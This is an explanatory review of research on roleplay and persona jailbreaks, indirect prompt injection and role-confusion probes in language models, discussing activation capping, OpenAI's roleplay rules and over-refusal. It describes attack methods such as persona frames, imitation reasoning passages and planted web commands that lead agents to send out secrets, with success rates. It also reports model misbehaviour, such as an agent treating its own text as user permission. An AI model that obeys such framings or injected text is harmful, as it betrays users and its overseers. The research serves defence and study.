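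The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Characters like the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The models' default Assistant responses, which the analysis had not used to find the direction, fell almost at the consultant's end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 covering the whole range of roles. They fell somewhere in the middle on the other leading directions, which were harder to interpret and varied more between models.

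So the biggest difference between one character and another, as these models represent them, is roughly how much the character resembles the Assistant. Lu and colleagues turned this into a more direct measure, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the average default response:

Assistant Axis = mean(default responses) − mean(fully played roles)

They recommend this version for other models, since nothing guarantees that the first principal component will always line up with the Assistant.

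For Gemma, the researchers could repeat the analysis on the base model, and the main directions were nearly identical. This is some of the best evidence for the persona selection model's claim that post-training picks from characters the base model already has. However, the base model was given the chat model's responses instead of acting out the 275 roles itself, so the result shows only that the two models distinguish characters in the same way when they process the same text.

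Lu and colleagues also used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed sentences about their job or personality. With steering towards the Assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants, more friendliness, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The direction therefore already represented something like a helpful professional before post-training, and seems to have become associated with being an AI later.

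### Pushing a model out of character

The researchers steered the chat models along the axis to test whether it influences their behaviour or only tracks the character.

The researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models normally accept these roles while still identifying as language models. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model developed at Alibaba. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. In the debugger role, the steered model identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. All three models took on new identities more often under this steering, though Gemma tended to take on nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose regardless of the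 prompt.

The prompt was the same each time, so the activations alone determined whether the model helped with economics or claimed a Brazilian childhood. This is direct evidence that the axis affects which character the model plays.

The test with harmful requests used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a question, drawn from an existing jailbreak dataset that covers 44 categories of harm. Each persona was a character likely to go along with the request. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the questions. An AI judge scored the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

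This effect is far larger than the average rise for GPT-3.5 in 2023, partly because the models refused or deflected nearly all of these questions when asked them alone. The older prompts could have about as large an effect on subjects that GPT-3.5 also normally refused. For questions about fraud, they raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.7% to 63.2%. However, harm here includes bigoted opinions voiced by a bigoted character as well as practical help with a crime, and a model can voice such opinions just by playing the part it was given.

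Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies. The model usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. For example, a character who wanted to disrupt polluting businesses recommended reporting them to regulators. This suggests that the axis affects more than refusals. Steering the other way made harmful replies slightly more common, until the text began to become incoherent.

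Distance from the Assistant is still a poor predictor of how dangerous a character is. Lu and colleagues gave models each of the 275 roles along with an unrelated question, then asked something harmful in the next message. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Moving away from the Assistant makes bad behaviour possible, but much also depends on which character replaces it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful replies.

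An assigned character can also wear off. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of a broker in illicit information and at first answered every unethical question. The model then moved back towards the Assistant with each of a series of ordinary explanations the user asked for, and by the end it refused the next harmful request about half the time. This fits a wider pattern in simulated conversations, where the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and editing kept models close to the Assistant.

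Some kinds of conversation can move a model away from its Assistant character without a story frame or an assigned character. In long conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed close to the Assistant, but they drifted steadily away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, even without a jailbreak. Qwen, talking with a simulated user who was cutting off contact with other people, eventually promised to be with the user forever.

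### A limit on how far the character can drift

Constant steering towards the Assistant risks making a model worse at its work. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a lighter intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position the cap allows. Suppose τ is 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If it is at 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to h and moves the model up to 5.

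The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions along the axis, based on a sample of 912,000 responses. Capping a single layer did little. They got the best results by capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to later part of the network. This cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction in harmful replies at roughly 50% in its own summary.

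Even a 60% cut would only bring a harmful-response rate of 65% to 88% down to between 26% and 35%, many times the rate for the same questions without a persona. The researchers also chose the cap's settings by comparing results on these jailbreaks and benchmarks, so it may work less well on prompts it wasn't tuned on. The cap also worked when they replayed a handful of longer conversations. Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

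### Is it the character that does the work?

A typical persona jailbreak combines a persona with a scenario and closing instructions about how to reply, and any of the three could cause the change in the model's behaviour. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined these parts separately. They tested four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and wrote four frames that each contained all three parts. They also paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form.

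The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests with no frame, and between 0% and 10.4% with a full frame. For three of the four models, the plain requests came with a standard system message that the framed ones lacked, so its absence could explain part of the drop.

A second experiment fixed this by keeping the system message the same and testing every combination of the three parts. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

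This result is evidence against the view that a frame works mainly by giving the model a new character, but there are two reasons to be cautious about it. First, the persona was added last, after the other parts had already overturned many of the refusals, so it had fewer left to overturn. Second, the personas came from respectable settings, such as historical case analysis. In the study by Lu and colleagues, analysts and researchers are very close to the Assistant, so a model asked to play one may barely have to change. Playing an extremist or a demon is a much bigger change. Neither study measured both a persona's distance from the Assistant and its effect on refusals using the same prompts, so personas may have a large effect only when they are far from the Assistant.

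Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much the models' activations differed between a harmful request and its harmless twin, and how much of that difference remained when they added the frame. In three of the models, 75% to 80% of it remained at the words of the request itself. At the last tokens before the reply, only 9% to 14% remained if the frame had succeeded, and 26% to 30% if the model still refused.

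Within the story frame, the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as it read, but much less of that distinction was present at the point where it began to answer. The researchers call this safety-relay attenuation and describe it as a pattern rather than a mechanism.

When the researchers altered the activations at that point to undo the effect of the scenario or the instructions, refusals rose, which shows that these activations influence the reply. But the correction was crude, since undoing the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

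These results fit two explanations. The model may have switched to a character who knows the request is harmful and doesn't mind, or it may still be replying as the Assistant, with the instructions around the request suppressing its usual objections.

### Characters in text that an agent reads

So far the frame has come from the user or from a system prompt. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested framings planted in the information an agent retrieves. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and handled 20 office tasks such as checking a calendar or summarising a file. The result of its first tool call also contained an instruction from an attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the agent then used a tool on the attacker's chosen target, not if it merely mentioned the target in a reply.

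The instruction had four versions that differed in style but called for the same action. The neutral version succeeded in 5 of 20 trials (25%), the one that presented the action as helpful to the user in 11 (55%), the one that claimed authority in 12 (60%), and the one that gave the agent a new persona in 15 (75%).

With 20 trials per style, these percentages are very rough. The gap between authority and neutral narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance (p = 0.054). If the framing made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Rashidi estimates that about 28 trials per style would have given the test a good chance of detecting a gap that size. The persona and authority versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.501).

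Rashidi concludes that no pairwise comparison was significant, but the study compared each style only with authority and didn't test the widest gap, between persona and neutral. Fisher's exact test, which the study used for the pairs it did test, gives a p-value of about 0.004 for 15 successes against 5, and this stays below 0.05 after a correction for the six possible pairs. That is decent evidence that the two messages had different effects on this model, but weaker evidence about personas themselves. The persona message also made the attacker's action compulsory, while the neutral one added it as a note, so some of the gap may come from the firmer tone.

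A quarter of the neutral attacks worked, even though they used no character, story or claim of authority. The agent never took the attacker's intended action when nobody had planted an instruction. A persona therefore wasn't necessary to make the agent act on text that should have had no authority. The agent may have mistaken that text for the user's, or it may have recognized the source and obeyed anyway.

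The choice of model made a larger difference than the framing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacker's instruction in 100 trials, with the text planted at five points in the task. In 9 of the 20 trials where the text was in the first tool result, Haiku didn't call any tools and so never saw the instruction. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and still did nothing the attacker wanted. All 100 trials used the authority style, so how Haiku would respond to a persona is unknown.

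### The largest closed models

The experiments on open models are good evidence that a prompt can change which character a model plays, and that this change affects what the model will do. There is not yet comparable evidence for the largest commercial models. Lu and colleagues point out that none of the three models they tested was a frontier model. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and they switched its reasoning mode off. All three were also dense models, which use the whole network for every token, whereas many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some parts at a time.

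A larger model might stay in the Assistant character more reliably, because its developers have put more post-training into that character, but it might also be better at playing other characters. A model that reasons before it replies may detect that a story is leading toward output it shouldn't produce, or it may reason as the character it has been assigned.

Outsiders can't repeat the steering experiments on a closed model, since only the developer has access to its activations. They can send it prompts and count the replies, as Gasmi and colleagues did, but a commercial chatbot often has filters around the model. A low success rate may mean that the model kept its character, or that something else detected the prompt and stopped the model from playing the part. GPT-3.5's refusal to add one and one in November 2023 is hard to interpret for this reason.

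## Can a model play a character without giving up its own rules?

Developers train chat models to play characters, and try to keep certain rules in force while the models do so. A model that refused to play anyone but the Assistant would avoid story frames altogether, but it would be little use to novelists, game designers, language teachers who want to practise shop conversations, or businesses that want to give their help desk a name.

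### What a character may change

In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a rule's authority level determines whether a character can displace it.

| Rule | Level | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid swearing | Guideline | An implicit request, such as asking for a realistic pirate |
| Do not lie | User | An explicit instruction from a user or developer |
| No erotica or extreme gore | System | No user or developer, though the rule exempts artistic contexts where such content is appropriate |
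| No detailed instructions for serious harm | Root | Nothing, including a system message |

Fiction mostly doesn't count as lying. When a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, the model should make some up, because nobody expects them to be true. OpenAI lets businesses go further and have a model give a false answer to a sincere question. In one of its examples, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep that secret. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI also warns that companies that use a model's output to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies.

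But a business can't use a persona to override every rule. In another example, a system message introduces a special testing mode in which no safety policies apply, and the model should still refuse a request that breaks a root rule. The model also shouldn't let a user confuse it into playing a different persona to get around higher-ranking instructions.

Refusing doesn't always mean dropping the act. Asked for dangerous instructions in iambic pentameter, the model should decline in iambic pentameter.

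The rules also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe principles added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, which say the model should refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay". An update in August 2026 clarified which kinds of relationship between the model and a teenager are appropriate.

### Orders inside a manuscript

Characters in fiction often give orders. If a novelist asks an agent to proofread a chapter in which a captain tells the crew to burn the letters, the agent should not search for letters to delete. OpenAI handles this by giving quoted text and attached files no authority by default, the same as tool output.

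A user or developer can give quoted text some authority. In one example, a shop's developer quotes a customer's preferences and asks the model to follow them only on style. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each reply and whatever shipping discount the customer wants. The model should say thank you and refuse the discount, rather than ignore both preferences.

People often paste text without quotation marks, so the model has to guess where the pasted part begins. OpenAI asks the model to do its best and to check with the user before taking any step that would be hard to undo. But if the model mistakes a pasted passage for the user's own words, it will treat that passage as having the user's authority.

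### The count and the wells

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which Count Morrow, who wants to own every well in a drought-stricken village, talks the villagers into selling. The model might have him falsely announce that the water has gone bad and add, "Sell me the wells, and the danger becomes mine alone." The lie has to be persuasive for the scene to work.

Suppose a novelist asks a model to play a Count who tells villagers their water is bad so that he can take their wells. The model's goal is to write a good scene for the novelist, so it can also plant a clue that the water is clean or let a villager see through the lie, though neither would suit the Count. If the novelist stops the story to ask whether the water really is bad, the model should answer that the Count made it up, whereas a model that had adopted the Count's goal would have a reason to keep lying.

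Then suppose the user wants the same speech as a letter to a real neighbour, with an offer for a real well. The wording would barely change, but the lie would now have a real victim, and the model would be helping with a fraud.

The važ test, then, is how someone could use the text outside the story. A burglar in a novel can open a safe in half a sentence. If the user keeps asking for the make of the safe, the tools and the exact order of the steps, the answers could help a real burglar but wouldn't improve the scene. OpenAI's ban on detailed instructions for serious harm makes no exception for context, so it applies whoever recites them. The model should also refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given someone else the same information.

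An agent's role-play may stop being only fiction when the agent acts. An agent playing a merchant can write that he sold his cargo, but if it places an order through a real trading account, the order is real. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should assume its actions have real effects unless explicitly told otherwise, even when it is probably in a simulation. A story frame that only hints that nothing is real should therefore not change that assumption.

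Persuasion is the hard case because the Count's speech contains no instructions, yet it would persuade real villagers about as well as fictional ones. OpenAI forbids recruitment pamphlets for violent extremists even with a disclaimer attached, but a serious novel about a recruiter needs some of the recruiter's rhetoric. Careful editors might well disagree about how much it needs.

OpenAI also accepts that people will sometimes use framing to get information the model would otherwise withhold. It says the model should describe common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper but refuse to give tips to a shoplifter, even though a shoplifter can easily claim to own a shop. The company calls this "not ideal" and treats it as misuse by the person, which it handles under its usage policies.

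These are aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them.

### Does the model believe its lines?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. They chose historical characters because it is fairly clear what these people believed and which of their beliefs were false. Their Darwin character, for example, should accept that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists, but reject the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both claims are false, a model that is only acting should represent both as false, while one that has taken on Darwin's beliefs should represent the aether claim as true.

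The researchers used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five of them typical people of a period, with 120 statements of each kind per persona. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They created the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning (further training) on 300 answers given in character
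- Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains a written account of the character's voice and outlook into the model.

To measure what the model represented as true, the researchers trained a truth probe on its activations for 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. To test behaviour, they presented a false claim as something the model had said, replied that many experts disagreed, and counted how often the model maintained the claim. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

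For comparison, they trained models to show emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training, as in the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues. Here the narrow training was on bad medical advice. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
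| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With only a system prompt, the model gave the character's identity every time the researchers asked. Yet prompting, like fine-tuning on answers in character, barely changed what the model represented as true. There was a small shift toward the character's beliefs, since probe scores for false statements fell less when the character would have believed them, and this held for all 15 personas under a system prompt.

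In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, then admits when challenged that he is no physicist. Darwin's modesty might explain part of this, but not all of it, because the fine-tuned models stood by 65% of the claims that the character believed and that are also true today. The researchers guess that models are "very good at pretending to be wrong".

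The misaligned model, by contrast, defended false claims of the kind its training had encouraged 56% of the time and ordinary truths only 35% of the time, even though just 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. The probe's output changed most on statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who committed them, which have little to do with medicine. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play draws on a character the model already contains, whereas this training partly changes the model's view of the world.

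The contrast in the table is somewhat less clean than it looks, because the figures come from different statements. The +0.28 is for the atrocity statements, where the shift was largest, while many of the role-play statements are about old science. A character trained with the same recipe and amount of data still shifted the probe less, which suggests that the difference is real. The researchers also raise the possibility, which is harder to rule out, that the probe responds to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to whether the model takes it to be true.

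Open Character Training also suggests that role-play is not always superficial. The training made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often, without a malicious character. A persona that a company has trained deeply into a model may therefore differ from one that a user has just typed.

None of this tests whether a model will break its own rules while playing a character. Knowing that a claim is false doesn't stop a model from asserting it, and the experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that, similarly, knowing that an output is harmful doesn't stop a model from producing it. A model that keeps its knowledge while in character has what it needs to step out of the role at the right moment, but it may not do so.

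### Characters who know too much

If a model keeps its own knowledge while playing a character, that knowledge should show when the character is supposed to be ignorant. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving three small open models roles ranging from kindergartener to university teacher. They used 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, from elementary school up to A-level, the exams English students take at about 18.

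When the prompt only named the role, the models correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions above their character's level, and their overall accuracy was almost the same as with no role. An AI judge scored how well they sounded like the character at 1.2 to 1.5 out of 2, so a model could write somewhat like a small child and still correctly answer questions too hard for one.

A fuller description of the role lowered the figure by at most 2.5 percentage points. Telling the models to answer "I don't know" to anything the character couldn't answer worked much better for two of them. Gemma fell from 84% to 37% and Qwen from 90% to 43%, while OLMo stayed at about 80%. Sarapat and colleagues got OLMo down to 25% by spelling out the character's limits and writing the opening of its reply. But guessing would also score 25% with four options, and OLMo's accuracy on questions the character should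 have managed fell from 88% to 51%, so it had become worse at exams in general rather than playing a child well.

Exam questions are a slightly odd test of role-play because they invite correct answers. A model told that it is a kindergartener and given a calculus problem might reasonably treat the role as a request about style. Gemma and Qwen could evidently hold back their knowledge once the prompt made clear that they should. Still, a business that gives its chatbot an ignorant character shouldn't rely on that character to keep information confidential.

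### How strict should a model be?

One argument for strictness is that anyone can type a story frame, and persona jailbreaks worked most of the time in the tests by Lu and colleagues. Answering a harmful request may help someone do serious damage, which is worse than the time a writer loses when a story is wrongly refused. Some users may also need protection from the role-play itself. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI justifies its stricter rules for teenagers partly on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults.

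However, most people who set up a story just want to play it. Their prompts look much like jailbreaks, so a model that treats every story frame as suspect will refuse many players to stop a few attackers. Even a narrower rule can block harmless stories. For example, a ban on violent immersive role-play, read literally, would stop a fifteen-year-old from playing a character who fights a dragon.

OpenAI treats needless refusal as a fault. Its examples of violations include declining to write a rap about cats because the user wants a swear word in every line. Since GPT-5, its models are usually meant to give as much safe help as they can rather than refuse outright. In fiction, that could mean writing the scene but leaving out instructions that would work in real life.

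Making a model resist story frames can easily make it refuse harmless requests too, as happened when Chowdhury and colleagues undid a scenario's effect on their models' activations. But that experiment doesn't show how often commercial chatbots refuse to help novelists. A useful test would mix harmless scenes about villains with harmful requests presented as fiction and report the refusal rate for each, because a model that refused everything would score well on the harmful requests alone.

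There is a better case for restricting what a model produces than for restricting which characters it plays. Asking for a villain is weak evidence of bad intent, and harmful instructions work just as well when they are attributed to a villain. Qwen came close to working this way under activation capping, when it kept playing the information broker but stopped giving the illicit help.

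## Does a model identify a speaker by the tag or by the style?

Who wrote a passage is a question of fact, while whether a model should stay in character is partly a matter of judgement. The role tag always identifies the writer, but in ordinary use the writing style does too. Users ask questions and make requests, tools return data, and a model's reasoning reads like notes to itself. A model that ignored the tags and went by style would almost never be wrong, so we can't tell from normal conversations which one it relies on.

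*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., ICML 2026) put text written in the style of one role inside the tags of another, then measured which role the model's activations matched. They usually matched the role suggested by the style.

### How a role probe works

The test needed a measure of role that didn't already depend on style. A classifier trained to predict each token's role from a model's activations during real conversations could still depend on style, because nearly everything inside user tags in those conversations also sounds like a user. It could do well just by detecting questions. If it then labelled a question on a web page as user text, that wouldn't show that the model had also treated the question as user text.

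Ye and colleagues therefore built training data in which style was no help:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, such as an advert for a barbecue class, that didn't belong to any role.
2. They placed each passage, word for word, inside the tags of each of the five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which made 1,250 versions.
3. They ran every version through the model and recorded the activations at each token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
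4. They trained a classifier to predict from those activations which tags surrounded the token.

The advert is identical in all five versions, so if the activations at the word "class" differ, the tags must be responsible.

The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression, one of the simplest there is:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is the model's activations at one token, w_r and b_r are numbers learned for role r during training, and the sum runs over all the roles. Each role gets a score, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a token scores 2 for reasoning and 0 for each of the other four roles, its probability of being reasoning is e²/(e² + 4), or about 65%. Ye and colleagues call the probability that a token is reasoning "CoTness", after chain of thought, another name for a model's reasoning, and the equivalent for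 the user role "Userness".

Many models place their reasoning inside the assistant message, so the final reply always comes after the reasoning. A probe might therefore learn to recognise text that comes late rather than text with an assistant tag. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block before each assistant passage, and matching filler at the start of the other versions.

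They kept a probe only if it was accurate on neutral passages it hadn't seen and also identified the roles in real conversations, which its training data didn't include.

Style never varied with the tag in the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't learn to use style as a clue, but it also wasn't trained to ignore style. If a model represents "inside reasoning tags" and "written like reasoning" along two separate directions that partly overlap, the probe might respond to both. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single feature for the two, though a footnote says this holds only up to overlapping projections. The probes can show that style and tags push the activations the same way, but not that the model lacks a cleaner record of the tag somewhere else.

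### A conversation about tomatoes

The first experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. In a short conversation, a beginner asks how to grow tomatoes and then whether to plant them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. The model reasons briefly before each reply.

Ye and colleagues ran the conversation through the model three times. The first version had the correct tags, the second had none, and the third had the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and replies, inside a single pair of user tags. The words of the conversation never changed. These are the average scores for each kind of text:

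| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Replies, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probes pass the validity check in the first column. With correct tags, the user's messages scored only 3% for reasoning and the replies only 5%.

More surprisingly, the second column shows that the scores barely changed when the tags were removed, even though the probes had learned only how tags affect activations. Something else in the text was affecting the model in the same way as a tag, probably the style of each part.

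In the third column, all the text was tagged as the user's, so the tag conflicted with the style of the reasoning and the replies. The reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, and the replies scored 1% as user text. Restoring the user tags on the user's own messages raised their score from 75% to 82%, so tags had a small effect when they matched the style and almost none when they contradicted it.

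This result comes from one conversation on one model, and the model was probably a favourable choice. In a less formal account of the work, Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested clearly separated the user role from the assistant role, but few separated reasoning as clearly. They single out gpt-oss-20b as especially good at this. The clear result for reasoning may therefore be hard to reproduce on other models.

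### User text inside tool tags

The larger experiment tested the conflict that matters most for agents, in which text that sounds like a user arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues took the human side of 200 conversations from two public collections and had each of four open models write its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in that model's style. They then compared each model's activations when the text had its correct tags with those when the whole conversation was inside tool tags.

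For the users' messages, the results were:

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | about 76% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points. It affected text in the assistant's style even less. That text still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text inside tool tags. If the models identified speakers by the tags, the middle column would be close to 0% and the last close to 100%.

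The table uses activations from the middle of each network, so it might not show whether a model identifies the roles correctly in later layers. The researchers checked every layer and found the same pattern, with no shift towards identifying roles by their tags in the deeper layers.

These numbers probably overstate how strongly a model identifies a real injection as user text. A whole conversation inside tool tags still alternates between questions and answers, which gives a clue to who wrote what. An attacker's instruction on a web page is usually a line or two surrounded by much more text. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues measured commands planted in web pages and found an average user score of 51% and an average tool score of 33%. The model still tended to treat the command as the user's rather than as part of the page, but by a much smaller margin.

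All four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, and outsiders can't apply the method to closed models. Other researchers have started to use it on open models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), for example, trained similar probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and got mixed results when using them to detect attacks.

### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

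To test whether the activations affect what a model does, Ye and colleagues chose the role that a model has most reason to trust, its own reasoning. A model reasons before it replies so that it can act on its conclusions without working everything out again. Text that passes for the model's reasoning might therefore escape the scrutiny that a user's argument would get.

One such attack was first developed in late 2025 for a contest in which OpenAI invited people to find weaknesses in its models, and it won. The attack paired a harmful request with a passage that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the model should comply. Both were in a single message inside user tags, so a model that identified speakers by their tags would have treated the passage as text written by the user.

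Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. When they sent the requests alone, at most 4% succeeded on any model. When they added the imitation reasoning, about 60% succeeded overall, with rates over 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. Ordinary jailbreaks did no better than the plain requests, but the comparison with jailbreaks is less safe than the one with plain requests because Ye and colleagues took the jailbreak figures from OpenAI's own reports and didn't run those attacks themselves.

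Agents were also vulnerable. When a web page contained only a fake user command to send out a file of secrets, most models obeyed in 0% to 2% of attempts, although gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%. When the page also contained imitation reasoning, models obeyed in 56% to 70% of attempts.

A high success rate alone doesn't prove that a model mistook the passage for its own thinking, because the argument in the passage might have persuaded it. Two further experiments addressed this possibility.

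In one experiment, the researchers replaced the arguments with absurd ones that made permission depend on something irrelevant to the request. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible arguments, so compliance evidently depended little on whether the reasons were plausible.

In the other test, they had a second AI model reword each passage to make the same case without the vocabulary and sentence structure typical of the target model's reasoning. The two versions mean much the same thing to a human reader, but the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing a single two-word phrase lowered the rate by 19%.

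The probe scores changed along with the behaviour. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitation passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. Ye and colleagues think this is because the imitations have a higher concentration of reasoning's typical features than real reasoning does. After the rewording, the reasoning score fell to 29% and the user score rose from 3% to 63%, so the model now mostly represented the passages correctly, as part of a user's message.

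An imitation's reasoning score started low and climbed as the model read more of the passage, while a reworded passage's score never climbed as far. Ye and colleagues speculate that this gradual rise could help explain why some very long jailbreaks work, but they haven't tested the idea.

Together, these two experiments are the best behavioural evidence that style matters. If the argument worked by persuading the model, it should have become less effective when its logic was made ridiculous and stayed effective when it was reworded, but the opposite happened. However, Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, acknowledged in an online discussion of the work that the rewording changes many things at once, so some of the drop could come from something other than the model's judgement of who was speaking.

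Ye and colleagues also pooled all 626 attempts, half with the original passages and half with the reworded ones, and grouped them by reasoning score. Success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But the reworded passages mostly had low scores and mostly failed, so much of this rise may reflect the same drop in success from 61% with the original passages to 10% with the reworded ones.

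### Text that claims to come from the user

Removing the style wouldn't work for an ordinary injection, in which text on a web page passes for the user's, because users don't share a recognisable style the way reasoning models do. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the attacker's command the same and varied the text around it.

The researchers wrote 212 frames for the command. Of these, 73 stated plainly where the text came from, 42 used the message format of another chat model, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 contained no information about a speaker. Some frames attributed the command to the user, and others to a tool or the assistant. They placed the framed command in one of ten Wikipedia articles and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a file of made-up credentials to an outside address.

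They measured the user score only on the words of the command, not on the frame or the rest of the article. Only 24% of the frames attributed the command to the user, but these made up the entire top 5% by user score. The attacker's claim about who was speaking changed how the model represented the words that followed, in the same direction as a real user tag would.

The score also predicted whether the command would succeed. In 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers measured the score before the model produced any output, so it couldn't simply be a side effect of the agent's decision to comply.

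Ye and colleagues tested whether frames that name the user succeed more often for some reason unrelated to the model's judgement of the speaker. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from both the user score and the role the frame claimed. The coefficient on the user score was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. For two frames that claim the same role, a user score 10 points higher multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, which would raise a 20% chance of success to about 31%. Even among frames that all named the user, those that produced higher user scores succeeded more often.

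This is a stronger test than the pooled analysis of imitation reasoning because the command never changed and the score had predictive power beyond the obvious difference between the frames. But it covers only one model and one command, and researchers still dispute whether role confusion causes the agent to comply or only accompanies compliance.

A model identifies a speaker by more than style. The command was in the same style every time, but the claim about its source changed, often in the form of a speaker label. A real tag is one clue among several, and the only one an outsider can't forge.

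This confusion can occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command in its own message, then later treats it as a real instruction from the user. An agent that is supposed to ask before doing anything drastic could, in effect, give itself permission.

### Position and layout

A model seems to identify a system message mainly by its position. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a genuine system message, with its correct tags, at the hundredth token. The text that came first had a system score close to 100%, and the score declined almost steadily from there. The inserted system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

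Identifying a system message by its position is the same kind of shortcut as identifying a speaker by style. System messages nearly always come first, so training rarely requires a model to distinguish having a system tag from being at the beginning.

The system score also helped to predict behaviour when the system message and the user's message contained conflicting instructions. In a test of gpt-oss-20b on 160 such prompts, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for prompt length was only 0.59. Ye and colleagues caution that developers train models on system messages in very different ways, so this finding may not carry over to other models.

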